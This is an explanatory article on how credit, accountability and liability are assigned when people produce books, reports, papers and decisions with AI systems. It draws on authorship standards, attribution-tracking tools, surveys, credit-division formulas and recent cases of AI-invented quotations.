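# Credit and accountability in work made with AI systems

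## What credit and accountability mean in shared work

When a person and an AI system produce a text, a program or a scientific result together, other people have to decide who gets recognition for it and who answers for its mistakes. Editors, employers and courts had rules for this long before chatbots, but they wrote them for people working with other people. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fit those rules badly. They can do a large part of the work, yet nobody can dismiss them, sue them or hold them to a promise. The word "responsibility" adds confusion because it covers several different things, and a single case can involve some of them without the others.

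### One book and four questions

In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about what AI does to truth. About a week later The New York Times reported that the parts it examined contained more than half a dozen misattributed or invented quotations (*Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, reprinted in the Miami Herald). Rosenbaum replied that the acknowledgments had disclosed his use of ChatGPT and Claude. In a statement quoted by The Daily Beast, he added that this "does not excuse these errors, of which I take full responsibility", and promised to correct future editions.

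*Credit* is recognition or reward for a good result. Rosenbaum received plenty of credit, through the foreword, the launch and a name on the cover, before anyone checked the quotations.

*Causal responsibility* is how much a party's actions contributed to an outcome, whether or not the party deserves praise or blame. The chatbots generated false quotations, Rosenbaum put them in the manuscript, and the publisher printed them. If any one of those steps had not happened, readers would not have seen the errors. Many parties can therefore share causal responsibility, including machines and people who did nothing wrong.

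*Accountability* is the duty to explain a piece of work, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Rosenbaum accepted it in that statement. A chatbot can generate an apology on request, but it has no reputation to lose. The person who bears the consequences need not be the one who caused the problem. Northeastern University describes a horror novel that the publisher Hachette withdrew in March 2026, before release, after people online accused its author of using generative AI. The author denied this and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, but even if that account is right, the author lost the publication.

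*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. A public apology does not by itself oblige anyone to pay. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a 237-page report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that, according to Newsday, contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment and references to nonexistent academic papers. Deloitte stood by the substance of the report but agreed to repay the last instalment of the contract, which Malay Mail (2025) valued at A$440,000 in total. Because the two sides settled by agreement, the case doesn't show what a court would have ordered.

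KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). By November, Accenture had been accused of publishing as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies, according to Cawley (2026) in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*. KPMG exercised accountability by withdrawing its report, whether or not UBS or anyone else had a legal claim against the firm.

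### How people share credit with other people

Medical journals have a detailed rule for tying credit to accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations on how journals should handle manuscripts. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, a person counts as an author only by meeting all four of these criteria:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
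2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version for publication;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part get a proper investigation and an answer.

People earn credit for a paper by contributing to the work and the writing, and they become accountable for it by approving it and agreeing to answer for it. Nobody is supposed to get one without the other. Co-authors are also accountable for more than they contributed. A statistician who ran one analysis agrees to answer for the whole paper, and should be able to name the co-author responsible for each of the other parts.

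The committee anticipated that some people would be wrongly left off papers and others wrongly added. Anyone who made a substantial contribution must get the chance to review and approve the draft, so senior colleagues may not exclude someone by never showing it to them. Someone who only raised money, supervised the group generally or polished the language belongs in the acknowledgments. Editors should ask for written permission from anyone acknowledged, since readers may take an acknowledgment as an endorsement. If the authors can't agree on who qualifies for authorship, the institution where they did the work should investigate, not the journal.

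Authorship practice is looser than the criteria. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* calls them "not always practical" and notes that papers often carry "honorary" authors who do not meet them. Long before LLMs, people were taking credit for work they had not done.

A byline also doesn't show who did what. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, addresses this with a fixed list of 14 roles. It dates from 2014 and became an American national standard, maintained by the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), in 2022. By then more than 50 organisations were using it, most of them publishers, with thousands of journals between them (Library Learning Space, 2022). Five of the roles in NISO's *CRediT Taxonomy* (2022) concern the research itself: conceptualization, methodology, investigation, formal analysis and validation. Three more cover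 software, visualization and data management, and two cover writing, with the first draft kept separate from later review and editing. The last four are for supervising, running the project, raising money and supplying resources. Each role has a short definition. Conceptualization, for instance, covers ideas and the framing of the overall research goals.

CRediT gives a fairly thin description of who did what. ICMJE points out that lists of contributions leave open what amount and quality of work should make someone an author. CRediT's 14 roles also don't include answering for the paper. That omission is deliberate, or at least consistent with NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, which presents the list as a complement to authorship.

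Both schemes only work if every contributor is someone others can question and sanction. ICMJE's procedures rely on approvals, signed statements, written permissions and investigations by an employer, and each of these requires someone who can consent, explain or face discipline. CRediT also depends on this, though less visibly. An entry such as "Formal analysis: J. Smith" is useful to a sceptical reader largely because the reader can contact J. Smith, whose career could suffer if the analysis was unsound.

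Now suppose an LLM did most of the formal analysis and wrote the first draft. The role labels would still be accurate, but a reader who doubts the regression would have nobody to write to. ICMJE bars chatbots from being listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for the work, and it holds humans responsible for everything they submit that involved AI. The human authors are therefore as accountable as before, even though they did less of the work. It is less clear how much credit they should get.

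### The credit–blame asymmetry

One influential answer is that credit should shrink and blame should not. Porsdam Mann and Earp (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, made the case with several co-authors in a short comment article. One of those co-authors, the philosopher John Danaher, quoted its central passage in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023). Together with a later restatement by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), it gives an argument with four premises:

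1. People deserve blame for a bad outcome if they brought it about recklessly or negligently, even if they never intended it.
2. People deserve credit for a good outcome only if they put in some effort, showed some talent or made some sacrifice to bring it about.
3. Generative AI lets people produce good outputs with less effort, skill or creativity than they would otherwise need.
4. Using AI does not excuse carelessness, so a person who puts harmful text into the world without checking it is as negligent as before.

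AI therefore makes credit harder to earn but does not change the standards for blame. In Rosenbaum's case, the author earns little credit for research from a quotation that a chatbot supplies in seconds. If the quotation is false, it does as much damage as one copied carelessly from a bad secondary source.

The original wording, that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit", is a bit misleading. On the argument's own premises, credit has always required effort, talent or sacrifice, so AI changes how many outputs clear the bar, not the bar itself. The conclusion therefore depends on how much effort and skill a given person actually put in, which will vary from one piece of work to the next.

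The premise about carelessness may be too mild. ICMJE warns authors that AI can generate output that sounds authoritative but is wrong. Someone who knows this and doesn't check the output has ignored a known risk, which seems worse than an ordinary mistake, so using AI could increase a person's blame for an error instead of leaving it unchanged.

Porsdam Mann and Earp also worried about how the asymmetry affects working life. Automation may move skilled people into supervising LLMs that produce the text or recommendations they used to produce themselves. This would create "achievement gaps", useful outcomes that no human worker can claim as an achievement, while the same workers could still be blamed when something goes wrong. Earp and colleagues add that this could discourage people from using AI, or from admitting that they do.

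Work done with an AI model still takes human effort. Somebody has to choose the problem, tell the model what a good answer would look like, throw out plausible drafts that miss the point and trace claims back to their sources. All of this takes skill, and some of it takes more knowledge of the subject than writing a passable first draft would. An opinion article in the human-resources magazine People Matters argues that employers should value a worker's progress from following an LLM's output to instructing the LLM and curating its work. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, starts from accountability and reaches a similar view, that people should keep their credit for verification, interpreting sources and taking final responsibility.

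This reply seems right, but it shows only that the premise about reduced effort is false of some AI-assisted work, so the asymmetry still stands for the rest. Public intuition may lean the same way, since in three of the four countries where Earp and colleagues ran an experiment, participants gave more credit to users of a model fine-tuned on their own past writing. Someone who directs and checks the work also earns credit only for doing that, just as an editor who commissions a fine essay and catches its errors deserves praise, but not for writing it.

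Checking a model's output, for example by tracing a quotation to its source, is skilled work that earns credit, and it also removes the main ground for blame. The gap between credit and blame is therefore widest for someone who prompts, skims and publishes, and much narrower for someone who verifies. A person who directs the model brilliantly but checks nothing gets real credit for the direction and full blame for the mistakes.

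Ye's position paper gives two examples in which credit and accountability do not match. They illustrate what can happen, but not how often it does. In the first, a scientist reviewing a conference paper submits model-generated objections that the scientist could not defend. The scientist is formally responsible for a judgment that nobody holds, which Ye calls an "unowned judgment". In the second, a journalist fully understands a story and stands behind it, but loses professional credit once colleagues learn that AI helped. Ye proposes identifying the judgments that matter most and requiring a person who can explain each one, endorse it and take charge of correcting it.

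### When nobody had enough control

In the cases so far, the person at fault could have been more careful. Rosenbaum, for example, could have looked up the quotations. Older writing on automation deals with situations where it is doubtful that the person could have been more careful.

A *responsibility gap* is a case where no person seems to have had enough control over a machine's action to deserve blame for it. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operator is responsible if the machine runs to the manufacturer's specification, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This rule fails for machines that learn while they operate, because their behaviour changes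 in ways that neither party can predict. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. Nobody ordered it to do that, and its maker could not have foreseen it. One obvious solution is for a human expert to verify each output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this for an automatic cancer-diagnosis system, because people would use such a system precisely where no expert is available. That objection is much weaker for a book or a consultant's report, which somebody can read before it goes out.

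The opposite failure is a *moral crumple zone*, in which people do assign blame, but to the nearest human, who had little influence over what happened. The term comes from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). It refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here a human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated systems had to recover the aircraft by hand while many alarms sounded. Elish does not dispute that they made serious errors. But American news coverage led with those errors and only later mentioned that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing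 the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest human. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, partly because months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of it.

Rosenbaum chose the tools and had every chance to check the quotations before the book went to print, so the idea of a crumple zone fits this case poorly. It fits much better when a manager gives a junior employee an hour to approve 200 pages of generated text.

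## Recording what the person and the AI system each did

To credit people for directing and checking an AI model, someone has to know whether they did so. The easiest way to find out is to ask them, and many disclosure rules rely on this, but people are bad at remembering what they did and are sometimes asked months later.

### Why memory is not enough

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested 184 adults in Britain and the United States, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant came up with 40 short ideas for practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote one sentence explaining each idea. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in all four combinations. About a week later, the researchers showed them their sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised,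 participants said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then answered the same question about the wording. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers.

| Idea | Wording | Right about the idea | Right about the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |

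People who had put an AI-assisted idea into their own words identified the source of the idea less accurately than the 50% expected from guessing, because they mostly remembered the idea as their own. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100, and their more confident answers were slightly less accurate. When the idea was a participant's own but the chatbot had helped with the wording, participants wrongly gave the AI a part in the idea about a third of the time.

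The participants didn't know that a memory test was coming, and they couldn't look at their chat history. A sentence about ocean plastic is also probably easier to forget than a chapter that took a month. But real projects often last much longer than a week and mix the person's and the AI system's contributions more thoroughly. An honest person could easily file a disclosure that gives the AI system too much or too little credit. The alternative to relying on memory is a *contribution record*, meaning evidence kept during the work that shows what the person and the AI system each supplied.

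### Records of words and keystrokes

The most direct kind of record labels each span of the finished text with its author. An early tool, described in *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023), stored a writer's prompts and highlighted the passages that the model had influenced. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version that stores the prompt and the model's full response with each AI-written span. If the writer types a sentence into the middle of an AI paragraph, the software splits the paragraph and labels the pieces separately. Readers see this history as marks on the page: masking tape over AI-written passages, smudges where AI changed the tone of existing text, and glue residue where the writer discarded an AI passage.

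DraftMarks counts text as human if it can match the text to keystrokes, and as AI if the text was pasted from another application. This crude rule would label a paragraph pasted from the writer's own notes as AI and a chatbot's paragraph retyped by hand as human. The source of an idea is even harder to record. In one of the tool's invented classroom examples, a student deletes an AI-written outline but keeps its structure. A teacher could find the outline by clicking on the glue mark, but it would not appear in a map that only marked who wrote which words.

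*Edit distance* is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the AI draft into the final text, so calculating it requires only those two files. Translation researchers have long used it to estimate how much work people put into correcting machine output, but found it unreliable, as Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* A small change can take more judgment than a large, mechanical one.

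In an experiment by Do and colleagues, thirty novices edited AI-written audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. They made 11.3 deletions per session in drafts written with a minimal prompt, against 1.1 in drafts written with professional guidelines. In the minimal-prompt drafts, 83% of the deletions removed something that a nearby clip already covered. Measured by edits, the human contribution therefore looks larger when the AI draft is worse. Editing the worse drafts did take longer, about 31 minutes instead of 14, but much of the extra work was cleaning up the draft. Edit distance also misses changes to timing, playback and voice, which Do and colleagues measure separately before combining all the measures in one index.

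Keystroke logs add information about how the text was entered. People who are composing pause to plan and go back to revise, and *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) analyzes typing data from 4,971 writers for these patterns. A simple statistical model using seven features of the typing scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The patterns are informative, but far too weak to prove that a particular student cheated. Version histories show when a paragraph appeared and what it replaced, and in software they can also name the AI tool behind a change. Like keystroke logs, they don't show where an idea came from.

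Saved conversations sometimes show what the person did, because they contain the suggestions the person rejected or reworded as well as those they kept. They leave out whatever the person worked out away from the chat, and they are hard to read. Siddiqui and colleagues gave 70 people who write for work a 600-word essay produced with ChatGPT. Half saw it with DraftMarks, and half saw the AI sentences highlighted beside the chat log. The DraftMarks group correctly answered an average of 4.29 out of seven questions about the essay and how it was written, compared with 2.86 for the chat-log group. Yet the chat-log group rated how well informed they felt about the writing process almost as highly, at 5.24 out of 7 against 5.74. The study used only one essay, and even the DraftMarks group got more than a third of the questions wrong on average.

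The log is even harder to follow when an AI agent edits a document directly, because the request is in one place and the changes are in another. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) proposes writing each request as a note in the document and linking it to the passages the agent changed in response.

### Tracing goals

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) begins with two imaginary students. One types every word of an essay, but an AI model proposed its thesis and restructured its main paragraphs. The other dictates every aim and constraint and uses the model as a typist. Span tracing would give the first student more credit than the second, which is the wrong order, at least for a teacher who wants to know who did the thinking.

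Their method, CoTrace, follows the goals of the work instead of its words. A goal consists of an outcome, such as a day's itinerary for Manhattan, and a set of requirements that someone could check one by one, such as a rest stop after lunch. An LLM analyses the saved conversation in four steps:

1. List the outcomes that the conversation aims at, and split every message into single actions, such as making a request or supplying some code. Mark each action as shaping the goals, carrying them out, or neither.
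2. Extract the requirements for each outcome. Find the action that created each requirement and any later ones that revised or deleted it.
3. Look for earlier actions that influenced each requirement. The influence is direct if the action itself stated or changed the requirement. It is indirect if the action only gave the other party a reason to state it, as a clarifying question or a flawed draft might.
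4. Add up the influences for each party, first for single requirements and then for whole goals.

When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the LLM's labels were right more than 90% of the time.

Kim and colleagues applied this to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI models accounted for only 11–26% of the goal-shaping, and they rarely set the overall aim. They contributed much more to the small decisions. In the chat logs that the researchers compared with autonomous agent logs, models contributed 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. In technical work, these requirements included constraints and correctness checks that users rarely thought to specify.

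Many of these logs come from GPT-4o and Gemini 2 generation models, so the shares may well be different now. The shares also depend on how people ask. In simulations where newer models played both the user and the assistant, the assistant's share of requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user could leave its requests vague.

Indirect influence is the most interesting part of the method but also the weakest. The researchers sorted 30 requirements that users had stated after some influence from the assistant. In 60% of cases, the user had seen a draft or something similar from the assistant and realised that it needed an addition or a change. The assistant has some causal responsibility for these requirements, but it would be odd to give it credit for a correction that a user asked for after reading a bad draft.

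Ten people also looked at CoTrace's analysis of their own travel-planning sessions. Afterwards, their estimate of how much of the work they had carried out fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale, though the numbers they saw on the screen may have influenced them. Their average estimate of their part in setting the goals hardly changed. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

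### A case where the records disagree

Suppose a librarian asks a chatbot for a 600-word memo proposing that the library open on Sundays. The librarian dislikes the chatbot's prose and rewrites nearly all of it, keeping only 90 of its words, but leaves the plan alone. A goal-level trace might find six requirements:

| Requirement | Where it arose |
|---|---|
| Propose Sunday opening to the council | Librarian's first message |
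| Keep the memo to 600 words | Librarian's first message |
| Ask for a six-month trial, not a permanent change | Chatbot's draft |
| Cover the cost by closing on Monday mornings | Chatbot's draft |
| Judge the trial by the number of family visits | Chatbot's draft |
| Promise that nobody will work two Sundays in a row | Librarian, on noticing that the draft ignored staffing |

The text record shows that the librarian wrote 85% of the memo, while the goal record shows that the chatbot supplied half of the requirements and indirectly prompted one more. Both records are accurate. The librarian deserves credit for the prose and for wanting to open on Sundays, but most of the proposal came from the chatbot. Counting requirements is also flawed, because it gives the word limit as much weight as the six-month trial.

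The goal record is more useful for accountability, because it points to decisions that the librarian may never have thought through. If a councillor asks why the trial should last six months, the true answer might be that a chatbot suggested it. The librarian put an AI idea in their own words, which is the combination that people remembered worst in the memory experiment, so a week later the librarian may sincerely believe that the trial was their own idea.

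### How creators judged their own traces

Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026), in *Who Shaped What?*, compared a record of people's interactions with an AI system to their own sense of what they had contributed. They built an experimental image editor called Roop, in which an AI model suggests changes to parts of a picture and the user can accept, reject or redirect them. Users can also paint over an area and type what they want there. Roop logs these interactions by region and shows them as a heat map, with warmer colours where there was more interaction. A region's score goes up by one point each time the user sends a chat message about it, previews a suggestion, asks for similar options, or rejects or applies a suggestion. Areas that the user painted automatically get the warmest colour.

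Twenty people recruited at a large software company edited one picture with AI suggestions and another without them. Fourteen rated their creative contribution lower when the AI suggested edits. The participants then circled the parts of the AI-assisted picture that they considered their own, the AI's or shared, before they saw the heat map.

Six participants either remembered something they had overlooked or reconsidered where an idea had come from. One had marked some buildings as mostly the AI's work, but after seeing the specific opinions they had given about the buildings, they wanted to mark them as more collaborative. Another remembered making a request about a road but still called the road the AI's, because they had given up and accepted a result they didn't want. A third agreed that the map showed where they had worked but kept their original marking. They had asked for cement and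 wreckage, but the AI had decided what these looked like.

Roop's scoring caused some of this disagreement, and the researchers may have added to it by describing the colours to participants in terms of human and AI creative effort. A finer map wouldn't remove it. One participant asked for zombies without any particular kind in mind, so the idea was the participant's and the design was the AI's, but both occupied the same pixels. Participants also interpreted repeated correction differently. One saw it as "doing the heavy lifting", while the person with the road saw it as losing an argument.

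Outside reviewers can disagree even more sharply. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, to review two students' chat logs with CoTrace. The reviewers broadly agreed on how the students had used the LLM, but one gave a student a grade of 0 and the other left the same student's grade at 100.

### Privacy, surveillance and staged records

A detailed record exposes what writers normally keep private, such as clumsy prompts, abandoned drafts and paragraphs they barely touched. DraftMarks asks for permission before it tracks anything, but Siddiqui and colleagues leave open whether writers should be able to redact the marks afterwards. Redaction would protect privacy but let writers remove the evidence that readers most want to see. Typing rhythm can also help identify a person, so Condrey's system stores only the timing of keystrokes, rounded to five-millisecond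 steps.

At work, the employer who keeps the record may also decide on pay and promotion. Ye warns that others may read a trace of AI use as proof that someone did less "real" work, which gives employees a reason to use private tools instead of logged ones. The record would then include only what employees didn't mind showing, and the most open employees would be the first to suffer for it. Ye proposes concentrating on the most important judgments, which doesn't require recording every prompt and revision. In the librarian's case, a dated note that the chatbot suggested the six-month trial, with the librarian's reason for keeping it, would provide most of the information needed.

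People can also stage a record. Condrey (2026) argues in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* that a typing log can confirm that a person operated the keyboard but not that the text originated with them. No log covers what happened outside the software that kept it. Contribution records are therefore more useful for helping honest people remember what they did than for catching dishonest ones. When a lot depends on who did what, a reviewer should also ask the person to explain the main decisions, since someone who adopted them without much thought will often struggle to defend them.

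## Turning the record into shares of credit

Suppose the contribution record in the librarian's case is complete and undisputed. It shows that the chatbot supplied half of the requirements and the librarian most of the words. A manager who wants to reward the librarian still has to decide how much a good idea is worth compared with a page of prose, which the record doesn't show. Ye likewise argues that traces in general can't settle whether AI involvement should reduce a person's professional credit. Settling that takes either a judgment about what matters or a formula, which usually relies on such a judgment without stating it.

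### How people weigh contributions

*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 employees of one large technology company who all had some experience with generative AI. Each participant imagined writing a text at work with a partner. The partner was an AI system for 77 of them and a colleague who did the same things for the other 78. The survey described 18 situations that differed in the type of help, the amount of writing and the partner's initiative. For each one, participants chose a point on a seven-point scale from sole authorship for themselves to sole authorship for the partner, with acknowledgment, secondary authorship and equal authorship in between. The researchers scored the answers from −3 to +3, where 0 means equal authorship and higher numbers mean more credit for the partner.

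| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Corrected outdated or wrong facts | −1.95 | −1.72 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about as much as the participant | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned the participant's notes into cohesive writing | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Wrote the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Wrote the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

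Participants gave more credit for content, such as new ideas, than for form, such as grammar and structure. They also gave more credit to contributors who wrote more. Initiative made a clear difference only when an AI system wrote the complete text. Participants gave the system more credit if it did this unprompted than if it did so on request.

AI received less credit than a colleague for most of the same contributions. When the partner wrote about as much as the participant, participants rated a colleague as an equal author and an AI system as a secondary one. The gap was smaller, and could be due to chance, for new ideas, fact-checking and turning notes into prose. Effort may explain part of the pattern, since a colleague gives up hours to draft ten pages and a model doesn't. Participants rated the amount of writing as more important for colleagues (4.24 out of 5, against 3.87 for AI)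 and initiative as more important for AI (3.95, against 3.46 for colleagues). Some reasoned that a model only writes because somebody prompted it.

On this scale, any credit the partner loses goes to the participant, so participants kept more for themselves after working with AI than with a colleague. But they were dividing credit for their own imaginary work, and He and colleagues suspect that addressing participants as "you" in the scenarios led them to favour themselves. Nearly a third of the sample also worked on generative AI in some way. Readers and employers elsewhere may well give less credit to people who work with AI.

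The averages aren't precise enough to use as shares, either. Two of the survey's questions were almost the same, one about asking the partner for "the full text" and the other about asking for "the complete text". The AI system scored 2.05 on the first and 1.85 on the second, and the colleague scored 2.70 and 2.47. Participants also followed incompatible rules. One capped AI at half of the authorship as long as a person directed and reviewed its work, but would make it the primary author of anything published without review. Another would acknowledge AI for its ideas but call it an author only if it had produced the whole work. The survey is decent evidence that people value ideas and synthesis above polish, but a manager can't use it to decide whether the chatbot's half of the requirements deserves 20% or 60% of the credit for the memo.

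### Three ways to divide 100

Dividing credit by formula seems more precise. Suppose a person working alone would produce a report worth 40, in whatever units the employer cares about, an AI model working alone would produce one worth 50, and the two together produce one worth 100. The joint report is worth 10 more than the two separate reports combined, and the difficulty is deciding how to divide that extra 10.

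Crediting each party with the value lost when it is removed can produce shares that add up to more than the total. If the value drops from 100 to 50 without the person and to 40 without the model, the person gets 50 and the model gets 60. These shares add up to 110 because both include the 10 that the person and the model add only by working together.

Dividing the 100 in proportion to what each could do alone makes the shares add up and gives the person about 44 and the model about 56. But this rule ignores how well the two work together. An editor who could not write a report alone but doubled the value of everything the model wrote would get no credit.

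The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s, is the average of what a party adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. The person adds 40 if they join first and 50 if they join second, for an average of 45. The model adds 50 if it joins first and 60 if it joins second, for an average of 55. The shares add up to 100, and each party gets credit for the collaboration as well as for its solo ability. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions, one of which is that a party who never adds anything gets nothing.

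Suppose the model improves and can now produce 80 alone. The person would still produce 40 alone, and the joint report is still worth 100. The person does exactly what they did before.

| Rule | Person's share, model alone at 50 | Person's share, model alone at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 50 | 20 |
| Proportion to solo value | 44 | 33 |
| Shapley value | 45 | 30 |

Under the Shapley value, each extra point that the model could have produced alone reduces the person's share by half a point, provided the joint report's value stays at 100. If the better model also raised that value to 130, the person would keep 45 points, though out of a larger total. The person therefore loses points only when the value the model could produce alone rises by more than the value of the joint report.

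The fall measures how replaceable the employee is, so it makes sense as a guide to bargaining power. An employer who can get 80 without an employee has less reason to pay for the remaining 20. But an employer who called this measure the employee's "contribution" would be cutting pay for unchanged work on the day a new model was released, on top of any pay cut for using AI at all. Two employees who did identical work with different models could get 45 and 30, so each would do better to use the weaker model.

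The rule is worse for authorship. A byline records who did the work, and someone who wrote a paper in 2024 didn't do less of it because a 2026 model could do more. Anyone who uses these formulas for authorship should at least compare the person with the tools available at the time.

Even then, somebody has to estimate the numbers. Running the model alone is easy, but the person can't redo the project unaided after seeing the answer, and even a perfect goal-level trace records only the collaboration that took place, not what the person would have done alone. What should happen to the model's 55 points is also unclear, since nobody can promote a model or pay it a bonus. In practice the employer would keep them. Under the ICMJE criteria, an author with 30 of the 100 points would still be accountable for the whole work.

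### Measuring influence over decisions

In many jobs, the person only accepts or rejects an AI system's recommendation, so they produce nothing that anyone could value separately. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a measure of the person's causal responsibility in such systems. Its main example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets and needs an operator to decide whether to engage them.

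The measure uses *entropy*, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when there are two equally likely options. Let Y be the system's recommendation and Z the final decision. The person's responsibility is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known. The general version of the formula takes account of everything that the automated system measured, inferred and chose, not only its recommendation. A score of 0 means that the system's output completely determines the decision, and a score of 1 means that it tells an observer nothing about the decision.

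Take a loan officer who approves or refuses applications with an AI system's advice. The system recommends each option half of the time, and the officer departs from the advice in 10% of cases, whichever option it recommends. Approvals and refusals are then also equally likely, so H(Z) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47

and the officer's responsibility is about 0.47. Someone who changes one decision in ten therefore gets nearly half of the responsibility, which shows that the score is not a share of the decisions. The formula gives some odd results for other officers:

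| What the officer does | Score |
|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation unread | 0 |
| Checks every recommendation carefully and finds nothing to change | 0 |
| Overrides 10% after spotting mistakes | 0.47 |
| Overrides 10% by rolling a ten-sided die | 0.47 |
| Ignores the advice and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of the advice | 0 |

The die scores as well as the expert because the formula depends only on how often recommendations and decisions go together, not on why they differ. Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system has no internal random noise, so any variation that the automation doesn't explain must come from the human. In the weapon example they also assume a perfectly rational operator, who would depart from the advice only because of their own information. An override does reflect judgment if both assumptions hold, but neither holds for a tired loan officer.

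The second row of the table shows the bigger problem with using the score to assign credit. An officer who checks carefully and finds no errors gets no credit for the checking.

The measure is more useful for finding out whether a job gives a person any real influence. Douer and Meyer calculated how a rational operator would behave if one object in five were a target. When the system was more than twice as sensitive as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's responsibility fell below 20%, and beyond three times it was close to zero. As with the Shapley value, a better AI system lowers the score of a person who hasn't changed. Douer and Meyer warn that a person in this position may become a moral crumple zone.

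The score is an average over many decisions by a system with stable behaviour, so it can't show who was responsible for one bad loan. It also requires the probability of every possible outcome, which is easy to estimate when the only outcomes are approval and refusal but practically impossible to estimate for a 40-page report. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrated the model, presented it as a proof of concept and left more complex kinds of automation to future work.

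### Subtracting what AI tools can reproduce

Mathematicians have had to think about credit quickly, because AI systems now solve many of the problems on which they used to build careers. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes a strict rule for judging a paper as a human contribution. Guo would subtract every component that standard AI tools can reproduce, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually". Credit would then go to what remains: choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or reformulation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics. Guo compares AI to high-speed rail, which carries people a long way to destinations they choose themselves.

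One advantage of this rule over the others is that an author gains nothing by concealing AI use or staging a record of manual work. Guo argues that nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from a paper's style, and therefore subtracts the same baseline from every paper. Guo still wants authors to disclose what the tools did, and would count a clear account of failed attempts and repairs slightly in a paper's favour.

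In the numerical example, though, this is the removal rule applied to the person. The person gets 100 minus the 50 that the model could have produced, which is 50. If the model could have produced 80, the person gets 20. That is a loss of 30 points, twice the loss under the Shapley value.

The real baseline has moved faster than that. Binder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the headline achievement in the middle of 2025 was gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Guo's essay appeared in late August 2026. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI released AI-written work on 372 open problems, with full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each problem took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. On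 November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Once tools like these are standard, a referee applying Guo's rule would have to subtract proofs that would have counted as major human achievements when their authors began writing them up.

Guo could reply that proofs were never the important part. Creating concepts and building theories would still count, and Guo thinks these may be worth more than solving a problem someone else supplied. But in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász warns that AI might soon become good at theory building too. If that happens, little would be left on Guo's list except choosing problems and taking responsibility, and willingness to take the blame would be a strange basis for awarding a prize.

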